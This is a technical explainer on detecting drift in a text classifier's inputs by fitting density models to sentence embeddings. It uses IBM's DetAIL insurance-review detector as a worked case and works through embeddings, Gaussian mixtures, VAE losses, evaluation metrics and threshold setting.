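# Detecting drift in a text classifier's inputs with density models over sentence embeddings

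## Text drift, sentence embeddings and density models

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Developers train it on labeled texts, check its accuracy on other texts of the same kind, and deploy it. The deployed classifier will also label texts unlike those it was trained on, normally without an error message, so the people who run it need another way to notice that the text has changed. One way is to turn the training texts into vectors, fit a probability model to those vectors, and flag new texts whose vectors have a low probability under the model.

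Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues (2022) describe a system of this kind at IBM in *DetAIL*. They trained a sentiment classifier to sort customers' reviews of insurance companies into favourable and unfavourable, using a collection of about 44,900 reviews, and deployed it on Watson OpenScale, IBM's platform for monitoring models in use. To demonstrate the detector, they gave it a sentence about parents being partly to blame for bad sleep, taken from a news corpus. The classifier would have labelled the sentence favourable or unfavourable, and either label would have been useless to an insurer. The detector flagged the sentence because its similarity score, 0.881, was below the threshold of 0.995.

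### What can change

Write $x$ for a text and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution of the two splits into factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ describes which texts arrive and how often, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which label is correct for a given text. From here on, drift means a change in $p(x)$ between training and production. If someone connects a clothing shop's review form to the insurance classifier, $p(x)$ changes at once, even though the correct label for any given text stays the same.

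A change in $p(y \mid x)$ means that the correct labels for the same texts have changed. Suppose premiums start rising by a fifth every year. "My premium went up ten percent" was a complaint when the training reviews were collected, but now it is closer to praise. If the same sentences keep arriving at the same rates, monitoring the texts alone will not detect this change. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, call a change in $p(x)$ alone virtual drift, a change in $p(y \mid x)$ alone real drift, and a change in both mixture drift. They point out that one can detect only virtual and mixture drift without labels.

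Writers use the terms for drift inconsistently. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, note that some writers call virtual drift "data drift" and reserve "concept drift" for real drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. The term "virtual" is also misleading, because virtual drift can substantially reduce accuracy. Accuracy is an average over the texts that arrive, so it falls if more of them come from regions where the classifier was always inaccurate, even if $p(y \mid x)$ stays fixed.

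Drift also varies in how it develops over time. The clothing shop's form causes abrupt drift. If the shop moves its customers over a few at a time, the drift is gradual, because two distinct populations coexist while the share of the new one grows. Incremental drift is a slow movement of a single population, as when insurance customers pick up new slang. Hinder and colleagues add drift that recurs, for instance with the seasons. Gradual drift produces some plainly odd texts early on, but incremental drift may never produce one if texts are always compared with last month's.

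### Why watch the inputs

The obvious way to check a classifier is to compare its labels with the correct ones, but those can be hard to get. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found 15 that report this difficulty: labels arrive late, never arrive, or become unobtainable because somebody acted on the prediction. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that in medicine, for example, a system's recommendation may change the patient's treatment and therefore the outcome that would have been used to judge the recommendation. That review also covers a workaround in which a language model extracts substitute labels from radiologists' reports, but someone then has to check those labels.

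No later event reveals whether an insurance review was favourable, so a person has to read it to label it. Tan and colleagues add that constant checking wastes labels, since the team throws them away whenever the classifier turns out to be fine. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis on the problem, concludes that accuracy is extremely hard, and often impossible, to estimate before labels arrive.

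The texts are available immediately and take no extra work to collect, but they give only indirect evidence. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many shifts are harmless, although in theory a shift can degrade a model arbitrarily badly. They suggest labelling the production examples that look least like the training data and checking the model's accuracy on them. Drift alarms in general seem best used in this way, to choose which reviews the insurer reads first.

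### Three ways to turn a review into a vector

A density model needs numerical input. Seldon's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews*, a tutorial for the company's open-source library Alibi Detect, explains that neither raw strings nor token numbers directly represent what a text means, so the library computes embeddings first and looks for drift in those. The tutorial notes that, strictly speaking, the detector then no longer tests for a change in $p(x)$, because the embedding model's training data and objective affect which changes the detector picks up. Rabanser and colleagues point out that reducing dimensions can give many inputs the same representation, so the inputs may shift while their representations do not. They guessed that this would be exceedingly rare unless someone caused it deliberately.

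Reordering the words of a sentence can easily change its meaning. A contented reviewer might write "The insurer paid, not the customer", while a furious one might use the same words to write "The customer paid, not the insurer".

**Averaged word vectors.** Word2Vec, which Mikolov and Corrado (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced, learns one vector per word from large amounts of text. It comes in two versions, which *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013) describes: one predicts a word from the words around it, and the other predicts the surrounding words from the word. Words that occur in similar company, such as "school" and "university", end up with similar vectors. GloVe reaches a similar result by fitting word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. To get a vector for a whole text of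 $n$ words, one averages:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the two sentences about who paid get the same embedding, and no density model can tell them apart. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, acknowledged that word vectors don't capture word order, and that the vectors for "Air" and "Canada" don't combine into a vector for the airline Air Canada.

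Madaan and colleagues trained a 300-dimensional Word2Vec model on the training texts. Before averaging the word vectors, they removed stop words (very common words such as "the") and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, which leaves little more than "insurer", "pay" and "customer" in this example. Several widely used stop-word lists include "not", and removing it can hide a negative opinion in a review. A plain Word2Vec model also has no vector for words absent from its training text, so the average may leave out the most informative words in a dress review.

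**Averaged BERT vectors.** BERT is a transformer, a neural network that computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens around it. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) explains that BERT also adds a learned vector for each position in the text. "Insurer" therefore gets a different vector near the beginning of a sentence than at the end, so the two example sentences have different averages. DetAIL's averaged vectors have 768 dimensions.

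Averaging BERT's token vectors doesn't guarantee that the distance between two embeddings reflects difference in meaning, because BERT's original training never compares one averaged vector with another. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested this on seven datasets in which people had rated how similar two sentences are. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and correlated that ranking with the human one. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, while averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore word order, scored 61.32. Using only the vector of BERT's special first token, a common shortcut at the time, gave 29.19.

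**Sentence transformers.** Reimers and Gurevych's remedy was to keep BERT and train it further on pairs of sentences. Their training data came from two collections, of 570,000 and 430,000 pairs, in which each pair carries a label: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two copies of the network with identical weights each read one sentence and average the token vectors, which gives embeddings $u$ and $v$. A small classifier then predicts the pair's label from both embeddings and their difference:

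$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,(u,\, v,\, |u - v|)\big)$$

$W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the softmax turns its output into probabilities for the three labels. Errors in this prediction are used to adjust the network itself, so the embeddings come to contain the information needed to judge how two sentences relate. After training, the small classifier is discarded and the network is kept. The network scored 74.89 on the same seven datasets. These figures are from 2019 and concern similarity judgements, so a ranking for drift detection needs its own experiments.

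Madaan and colleagues deployed all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a smaller descendant that produces 384-dimensional embeddings. According to the model card on DeepInfra's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page, its developers trained it on a billion sentence pairs with a contrastive objective, in which the model is given one sentence of a pair and has to pick out its partner from a set of randomly sampled sentences. The sample code on Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2 bf16 GGUF* page averages the token vectors and scales the result to length one.

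This training pulls paraphrases together, which a drift detector needs to avoid flagging reworded insurance complaints. It probably does less to separate the two example sentences, because randomly sampled sentences mostly concern other subjects and the task seldom depends on who paid whom. Three studies support this. *Sentence Smith* (2025) makes controlled edits that change a sentence's meaning and counts how often they cause an embedding model to make an error. Swapping the roles of two participants did so in 20.84% of cases, and negation in 29.17%. In *SenTest* (2023), the embeddings of sentences with shuffled words stayed notably close to those of the originals. In *Out of Order* (2020), models trained to spot duplicate questions kept more than 83% of their correct answers after one question in each pair was scrambled, though those models read both questions together and don't produce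 separate embeddings.

How much word order matters depends on the drift. *Baseline Needs More Love* (2018) trained a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, on texts with shuffled words. The network sorted questions by topic about as well as before, but on sentiment in Yelp reviews it dropped to roughly the level of averaged word vectors, because phrases such as "not great" depend on word order. So even an embedding that ignores word order should register a move from insurance to dresses, but a change in how insurance customers word their complaints is much easier to miss.

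### From vectors to an alarm

With an embedding function $f$ in hand, the rest of the pipeline is short. Embed every training text. Fit a density model $\hat p$ to the resulting vectors, ignoring the labels. For each production text, compute a drift score, for example

$$s(x) = -\log \hat p\big(f(x)\big)$$

and flag the text if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A sensible way to choose $\tau$ is to hold back some insurance reviews from the fitting, score them, and see how many each candidate threshold would flag by mistake. Madaan and colleagues leave the threshold to the user. Their score also runs in the opposite direction, with values near 1 for text that resembles the training set, which is why 0.881 counted as drift.

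If embeddings had only two coordinates, the density at a point would be the probability per unit of area there. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) includes a two-dimensional picture of this kind, with features relevant to the label on the horizontal axis and other features, such as subject matter, on the vertical axis. Suppose the unfavourable insurance reviews form a round cloud centred on (−2, 0) and an equal number of favourable ones form a cloud centred on (2, 0), each a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The density at (2, 0) is then about 0.080, so a square there with sides of 0.1 should contain about 0.08% of the reviews, or about 36 of the 44,900.

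A glowing review of a dress might lie at (2, 4). It is as favourable as the insurance reviews in the right-hand cloud, but its subject is very different. The density there is about 0.000027, roughly 3,000 times lower than at the centre of that cloud, and we would need about eighty datasets of this size to expect one review in an equally small square there. The classifier's boundary is the vertical line through zero, so it is as confident about the dress review as about the insurance reviews directly below it, and its confidence can't be used to detect the change in subject.

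The point (0, 0) is the exact average of the training reviews, but the density there is only about a quarter of the density at the centre of either cloud, because few of these reviews are lukewarm. A detector that measured distance from the overall average would rate a review at that point as the most typical possible.

Counting texts in little squares is impossible in 384 dimensions. Cutting each axis in half once makes $2^{384}$ cells, around $10^{115}$, and nearly all of them would be empty. A density model avoids this problem by assuming some structure. A Gaussian mixture model adds up several bell-shaped clouds like the two above. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs embeddings and gives a lower bound on their log-probability. Madaan and colleagues tried both and deployed the variational autoencoder.

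### One strange text or a strange month

The literature uses "drift" to describe both single texts and batches. Madaan and colleagues define it for a single text that differs from the training set, which other authors would call an out-of-distribution (OOD) text. Rabanser and colleagues treat checking a single example as anomaly detection. For a batch, they run a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that production and training data come from the same distribution. The test compares whole sets, so it cannot be used to tell whether a particular example is OOD.

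An outlier detector and a drift detector can each raise an alarm when the other does not. An insurance customer's review written in rhyming couplets may be flagged as an outlier even though $p(x)$ has not changed. Conversely, if all of next month's reviews come from the right-hand cloud, each one will look ordinary, but the unfavourable half of the distribution will be missing. Seldon's tutorial creates a similar case with film reviews, comparing a balanced reference set of 1,000 with sets in which 10% or 90% are negative.

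Counting flagged texts is a crude way to detect drift in a batch from scores for single texts. If the threshold flags 5% of ordinary insurance reviews, a batch of 1,000 independent ones should produce about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7. A batch with 120 flags has almost certainly drifted, but the count doesn't identify which of the flagged texts make up the excess of about 70.

### How to grade a detector

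To evaluate a detector, researchers score some texts that resemble the training set and some that they know to be OOD. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD text gets a more anomalous score than a random training-like one. Suppose four held-out insurance reviews get drift scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD dress reviews get 4, 5, 7 and 8. The dress reviews at 7 and 8 score higher than all four insurance reviews, and those at 4 and 5 score higher than three each. The dress review therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

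AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all eight would leave it at 87.5%. It doesn't show whether the threshold is well chosen, which requires the false-alarm rate, the share of training-like texts that the detector flags. A threshold of 3.5 catches all four dress reviews but wrongly flags one of the four insurance reviews, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 eliminates false alarms but misses two of the dress reviews. Arora, Huang and He report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts. With only four dress reviews, that means catching all of them, so the toy detector's figure is 25%.

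Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the person reading the alerts. Suppose 10,000 texts arrive in a day and 100 of them are OOD. A detector that catches 95% of those with a false-alarm rate of 5%, far better than the toy detector, raises 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so about five in six alerts waste the reader's time. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that report problems with badly configured alerts, which engineers learn to ignore.

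A detector can have a high AUROC even when the drift does not harm the classifier. Arora, Huang and He trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and tested it on Yelp's reviews of businesses. A detector built on a language model's probabilities separated the two sets of reviews with an AUROC of 98.7%, yet the classifier's accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.4%. They also trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on sentences from more varied genres. The AUROC was similar, at 96.7%, but accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9%.

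## How IBM's DetAIL fits and scores its density models

Madaan and colleagues built DetAIL in three versions and deployed the last of them. Each version cleans a text, embeds it and computes a similarity score that should lie between 0 and 1:

| Embedding | Dimensions | Density model | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Word2Vec vectors | 300 | None | Cosine similarity to the training texts |
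| Averaged BERT vectors (bert-base-cased) | 768 | Gaussian mixture | Log-likelihood divided by 768, then rescaled |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | Variational autoencoder | $e^{-\text{loss}}$ |

### Cleaning the reviews

All three versions first delete emojis, web addresses and HTML tags, so only the remaining words can affect the embedding. This hides some drift, such as insurance customers starting to express anger with emojis or spammers filling the review form with links.

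Madaan and colleagues remove stop words and reduce the remaining words to their dictionary forms, except when they use the sentence transformer, because it uses the entire sentence. They call the second version "BERT Word Embeddings", so it probably received the stripped text, as the Word2Vec version did. That would be an odd choice, because BERT learned to use a word's context from ordinary prose, which includes stop words and inflected forms.

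The sentence transformer, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, processes at most 256 tokens, according to the Sentence Transformers documentation page *Creating Custom Models*. A review that changes subject after the 256th token therefore gets the same embedding as if it had ended there. The model's last step scales each embedding to length 1, which strongly affects the threshold.

### Cosine similarity without a density model

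The Word2Vec version is a baseline that compares production texts with training texts by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Madaan and colleagues also tried pretrained Word2Vec and GloVe models. They report better accuracy with "Word2Vec", by which they apparently mean the model they trained themselves.

Each production review has a cosine similarity with each of the tens of thousands of training reviews, and the DetAIL paper doesn't state how these are combined into one score. The choice can determine whether the method works at all. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, unfavourable insurance reviews lie around (−2, 0) and favourable ones around (2, 0). Suppose for simplicity that half the training reviews lie exactly at each centre. A new favourable insurance review at (2, 0) then has a cosine of 1 with half of them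 and −1 with the rest, which average 0. The dress review at (2, 4) has cosines of 0.447 and −0.447, which also average 0, so the average doesn't separate the two reviews. The highest cosine does, at 1 for the insurance review and 0.447 for the dress review.

Even the highest cosine ignores vector length. Real clouds are spread out, so an insurance review could fall at (0.5, 1), in the same direction as the dress review, and their cosine would be 1. Such coincidences are much rarer in 300 dimensions than in two.

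### Fitting a Gaussian mixture

For the second version, Madaan and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture model to the averaged BERT vectors. Its density at an embedding $z$ is a weighted sum of $K$ normal densities:

$$\hat p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal N(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

$$\mathcal N(z;\, \mu, \Sigma) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)\Big)$$

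Here $d$ is 768. Each component $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$ (the weights add up to 1), a centre $\mu_k$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that sets the shape of the cloud. The expression $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre in units set by the covariance. In the two-dimensional picture, $K$ is 2, both weights are one half, and both covariances are the identity matrix.

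Fitting means finding the weights, centres and covariances under which the training embeddings are most probable. If we knew which cloud each review came from, this would be easy, because we could take the mean and covariance of each cloud separately. If we knew the clouds, we could work out how likely each review was to have come from each one. Expectation-maximisation, the standard procedure, starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. The expectation step computes the responsibility of component $k$ for review $i$, which is the probability that the review came from that component:

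$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(z_i;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

The maximisation step then refits each component to all $n$ reviews, weighted by responsibility:

$$n_k = \sum_i r_{ik}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{n_k}{n}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\, z_i, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i r_{ik}\,(z_i - \mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

In a small example, four reviews lie at −3, −1, 1 and 3 on a single axis, and the initial guess is two equally weighted clouds with centres at −1 and 1 and variance 1. The right-hand cloud's responsibilities for the four reviews are then 0.002, 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998. Its new centre is the average of the four positions weighted by these responsibilities, which is 1.87, and its new variance is 1.49. After further rounds the centre settles at about 1.97. It stays below 2, the midpoint of the two right-hand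 reviews, because the cloud keeps a small responsibility for the review at −1.

Each round of fitting raises the probability the model assigns to the training embeddings or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution overall. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

With 768-dimensional embeddings, nearly all of the mixture's parameters are covariance entries. A full covariance matrix is symmetric, so each component has $768 \times 769 / 2 = 295{,}296$ separate entries. With eight components, and counting the centres and weights, the mixture has 2,368,519 parameters. Madaan and colleagues had about 44,900 insurance reviews, or some 5,600 per component if they had used all of them and the components were of equal size. Each matrix needs at least 769 reviews to be invertible, so that is enough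 to compute them, but the estimates will be noisy.

The alternative is a diagonal covariance, which keeps only the 768 variances and treats the coordinates as uncorrelated within a component. It is far easier to estimate, but it can miss a text whose coordinates are unusual only in combination. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. For a text at (1.5, −1.5), the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre is 45 with the full covariance but 4.5 with the diagonal covariance.

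Madaan and colleagues don't state which covariance type they used. Full covariance is a reasonable guess because they write the number of components as `n_components`, the name of a setting in scikit-learn, a Python library whose mixture model uses full covariances by default.

### Choosing the number of components

Madaan and colleagues tried from two to eight components and kept the number whose silhouette score was closest to 1. The silhouette score measures how well a set of points separates into clusters. One assigns each review $i$ to a single cluster and computes $a_i$, its average distance to the other reviews in that cluster, and $b_i$, its average distance to the reviews in the nearest other cluster. The review's silhouette is

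$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score is the average over all reviews. It ranges from −1 to 1. With the four reviews above in two clusters, the review at 1 is 2 away from its neighbour at 3 and on average 3 away from the other cluster, so its silhouette is 1/3. The review at 3 has a silhouette of 3/5. The other two mirror them, which gives an overall score of 0.47.

Choosing the number of components by silhouette score is sensible for finding distinct groups of reviews, but a density model needs enough components to fit the distribution, even if they overlap. If nine in ten insurance reviews formed a tight cloud and the rest formed a much wider cloud with the same centre, a mixture would need two components to describe them well. A single component would overestimate the density at moderate distances from the centre and underestimate it further out, where some genuine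 reviews lie. The silhouette score would penalise the correct choice of two, because clusters that share a centre are not separated. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, which is presumably why the search starts at two. The procedure therefore couldn't have selected one component for the insurance reviews, even if that had been best.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is one of the usual tools for choosing among density models. It rewards a model for making the training data probable and penalises it for its number of parameters, $m$:

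$$\text{BIC} = -2 \ln L + m \ln n$$

$L$ is the likelihood of all $n$ training embeddings, and a lower BIC is better. With 44,900 reviews and full covariances, one more component adds 296,065 parameters. It lowers the BIC only if it raises the average log-likelihood per review by more than 35. This multiplies the typical density by about $10^{15}$, which is a gain of less than 5% on each of the 768 coordinates. With diagonal covariances, an extra component adds 1,537 parameters and has to raise the average by only 0.18. The covariance type, which Madaan and colleagues leave out, therefore strongly affects how many components minimize the BIC. The silhouette formula has no penalty for parameters.

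A simpler check would be to fit each candidate mixture to most of the insurance reviews and compare the mixtures' log-likelihoods on the rest. This directly measures how well a mixture describes new insurance reviews, but a mixture can describe them well and still detect drift badly.

### Rescaling the mixture's scores

The fitted mixture gives each production text a log-likelihood $\ell = \log \hat p(z)$. Madaan and colleagues divide it by 768, the number of dimensions, and then convert it to a scale from 0 to 1. In the 2022 version of their paper, they describe this conversion as min-max scaling, which maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. In the version published at the AAAI conference in 2023, they use the exponential function instead.

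With min-max scaling, the division by 768 has no effect:

$$\frac{\ell/768 - \ell_{\min}/768}{\ell_{\max}/768 - \ell_{\min}/768} = \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The scaled score also depends on which texts supply the minimum and the maximum. Suppose an insurance review has a log-likelihood of 1,100 in a batch where the values run from 600 to 1,400. Its scaled score is 500/800, or 0.63. If the batch also includes a page of computer code that someone pasted into the form, with a log-likelihood of −3,000, the review's score rises to 4,100/4,400, or 0.93, although neither the review nor the mixture has changed. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector would no longer flag the review.

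If the minimum and maximum come from each production batch, some text in every batch scores 0 and some text scores 1. The detector will therefore flag at least one text in a batch of only insurance reviews and pass at least one in a batch of only dress reviews. Taking the two values from the training texts avoids this, but then production texts can score below 0 or above 1. Madaan and colleagues don't state which texts they used.

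In the 2023 version, the division by 768 does have an effect:

$$e^{\ell/768} = \hat p(z)^{1/768}$$

This score is the geometric mean of the density per dimension. A computer can store it, whereas the exponential of a log-likelihood in the thousands is too large or too small to store. It also reduces the differences between reviews, so if one review's density is $10^{33}$ times another's, its score is only about 10% higher.

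Exponentiation also doesn't guarantee a score below 1, because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. If the coordinates of the BERT embeddings were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, a typical review would score about $1/(4.13\,s)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $s$ is below 0.242. Multiplying every embedding by ten before fitting would divide every score by ten, without changing which texts look most unusual.

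The two versions of the paper describe different scalings but report identical accuracy figures. Both scalings preserve the order of the scores within a fixed set of texts, so every threshold on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other, which could explain the match. One of the descriptions may also be wrong.

### The loss of the variational autoencoder

The deployed version replaces the mixture with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE assumes that each embedding $z$ has a hidden code $h$, a shorter list of numbers. To generate an embedding, one draws $h$ from a standard normal distribution $p(h)$, passes it through a neural network $g$ called the decoder, and adds normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each coordinate. The density of an embedding is then an average over all possible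 codes:

$$p(z) = \int p(z \mid h)\, p(h)\, dh, \qquad p(z \mid h) = \mathcal N\big(z;\, g(h),\, \sigma^2 I\big)$$

This is a Gaussian mixture with infinitely many components, one centred on the decoder's output for each possible code. It can follow curved shapes that eight Gaussians would describe badly, but nobody can compute the integral exactly when $g$ is a neural network. Expectation-maximisation is also impractical, because it needs the exact probability that each component produced each review. The tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) connects this method to VAEs. A VAE trains a second network, the encoder, to approximate those probabilities, and maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

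For an embedding $z$, the encoder outputs a mean $m_j$ and a variance $s_j^2$ for each coordinate of the code. Together these define a normal distribution $q(h \mid z)$ over the codes that might have produced $z$. To derive the bound, start from Bayes' rule, which holds for every code $h$:

$$\log p(z) = \log p(z \mid h) + \log p(h) - \log p(h \mid z)$$

The left side doesn't depend on $h$, so we can average the right side over codes drawn from $q$. Adding and subtracting $\log q(h \mid z)$ then gives the identity that *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) takes as its starting point, here with its terms rearranged:

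$$\log p(z) = \mathbb E_q\big[\log p(z \mid h)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h \mid z)\,\|\,p(h)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(h \mid z)\,\|\,p(h \mid z)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two densities. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The last term contains the unknown $p(h \mid z)$, but it can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on $\log p(z)$, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

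Training maximises the ELBO, or equivalently minimises its negative. Because the noise is normal,

$$-\log p(z \mid h) = \frac{\lVert z - g(h)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

If $\sigma$ is a fixed constant, the second part is the same for every text and training can ignore it. What remains is the loss in the form that *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives, with the KL term written out for normal distributions:

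$$\mathcal L(z) = \mathbb E_q\!\left[\frac{\lVert z - g(h)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(m_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \log s_j^2\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the distance between the original embedding and the result of encoding it, drawing a code, and decoding that code. The second term penalizes the encoder for outputting anything other than mean 0 and variance 1. If the encoder output those values for every review, this term would be zero, but the decoder's output could not depend on the review.

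Madaan and colleagues describe their loss as the sum of the reconstruction loss and the KL divergence, and compute the similarity score from it:

$$\text{score} = e^{-\mathcal L(z)}$$

DetAIL takes a small loss to mean no drift, because the network has learned to reconstruct insurance reviews and will do worse on anything else. It gives the range of the loss as zero to infinity, which implies that it leaves out the constant $\tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$. When $\sigma$ is small, that constant is a large negative number and can make the complete loss negative.

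### What a threshold of 0.995 allows

The arithmetic below uses only the threshold and example from Madaan and colleagues and the properties of the embedding model. The calculations themselves are not theirs.

The deployed detector passes a text if its loss is at most 0.0050, since $-\ln 0.995 = 0.0050$. The sentence about parents and bad sleep scored 0.8814, so its loss was 0.126, about 25 times the limit. Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how the program combines the errors on the 384 coordinates. It may add them, average them, or divide their sum by some $2\sigma^2$. All of these are common, and Madaan and colleagues don't state which they chose.

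The embeddings have length 1, so the squares of their 384 entries add up to 1 and average 1/384, or 0.0026. If the program averages the squared errors and the KL term is negligible, a broken network that outputs zeros for every text would have a loss of 0.0026 and a score of 0.997, and the detector would pass every text.

Other conventions lead to the opposite problem. In Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a page of examples for the same embedding model, "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great" have a cosine similarity of 0.8939. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, which here is 0.212. Imagine a VAE that receives the first sentence and reconstructs it as the second. The table compares its score with that of the broken network, again leaving out the KL term:

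| Treatment of the squared error | Score if the output is the paraphrase | Score if the output is all zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over 384 coordinates | 0.9994 | 0.9974 |
| Summed and halved ($\sigma = 1$) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Summed | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Summed and divided by 0.02 ($\sigma = 0.1$) | 0.00002 | about $10^{-22}$ |

A threshold of 0.995 passes both outputs with averaging but flags both with any of the other methods, even though the first output is a nearly ideal reconstruction.

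The literature on VAEs doesn't establish which row to expect. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that developers often fix the decoder's variance at 1, while *The Principles of Diffusion Models* describes $\sigma$ as a small constant. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) points out that $\sigma$ sets the weight of the reconstruction error relative to the KL term, and that the usual squared-error loss fixes $\sigma$ regardless of the errors' actual size. Averaging over 384 coordinates is equivalent to setting $\sigma$ to 13.9. A typical embedding entry is about 0.05, so with that much decoder noise, nearly all possible embeddings would be equally probable.

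Many developers also multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) shows that when the decoder's variance is constant, changing $\beta$ has almost the same effect as changing the variance. A VAE with variance $C$ and weight $\beta$ has the same gradients, up to a constant multiplier, as an ordinary VAE with variance $\beta C$. Two developers could therefore use these two setups to train the same network and get losses that differ by a factor of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5, a text that scores 0.980 under one loss scores 0.996 under the other, so a threshold of 0.995 flags it under only one of them.

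The published scores rule out a loss that only averages the squared errors and leaves out the KL term. A decoder trained on vectors of length 1 should produce vectors no longer than that, so its output should be at most 2 away from the original embedding. The average squared error over the 384 dimensions would then be at most 4/384, or 0.0104, and no text could score below about 0.990, but the sentence about parents scored 0.8814.

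If the program averages the errors but counts the KL term in full, the score of 0.8814 becomes possible, but more than nine tenths of the sentence's loss must then come from the KL term. Madaan and colleagues explain the flag by bad reconstruction, but the detector would have flagged the sentence mainly because the encoder gave it an unusual code. Under this setup, a network that ignores the code and always outputs the average training embedding has an average loss of at most 0.0026. A fully trained VAE should do at least as well, so its average KL term can't be above 0.0026 either. Its codes would then contain less than 0.004 bits of information about which review they came from, and its reconstructions would be practically the same for every review. This failure, called posterior collapse, would reduce the reconstruction error to a distance from the overall average.

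Summing the errors and counting the KL term in full wouldn't let most ordinary insurance reviews pass either. To pass, a review would need a KL term below 0.005, so all passing reviews would have nearly the same code and reconstruction. Each would also have to lie within about 0.07 of that reconstruction. The two sentences about the new movie are 0.46 apart, and insurance reviews surely differ by more than that.

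Madaan and colleagues may have summed the errors and given the KL term a very small weight. A review would then need a cosine similarity of about 0.9975 with its reconstruction to pass, which requires a large and precise code. They may also have rescaled the embeddings before training, or loaded the model in a way that skips the scaling to length 1, and either would change all of these figures. Without a complete specification of the loss, the 0.995 threshold has no definite meaning, and a team that copied it into its own VAE might flag every text or none.

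### Setting the threshold from held-out reviews

A threshold based on held-out insurance reviews doesn't require anyone to interpret the units. One puts it at a high quantile of their drift scores. With $m$ held-out reviews and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

$$\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 1,000 held-out reviews and a rate of 5%, that is the 951st score. If a new insurance review comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding this threshold. This chance is an average over possible held-out sets. For a particular set of 1,000, the true rate is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 5%.

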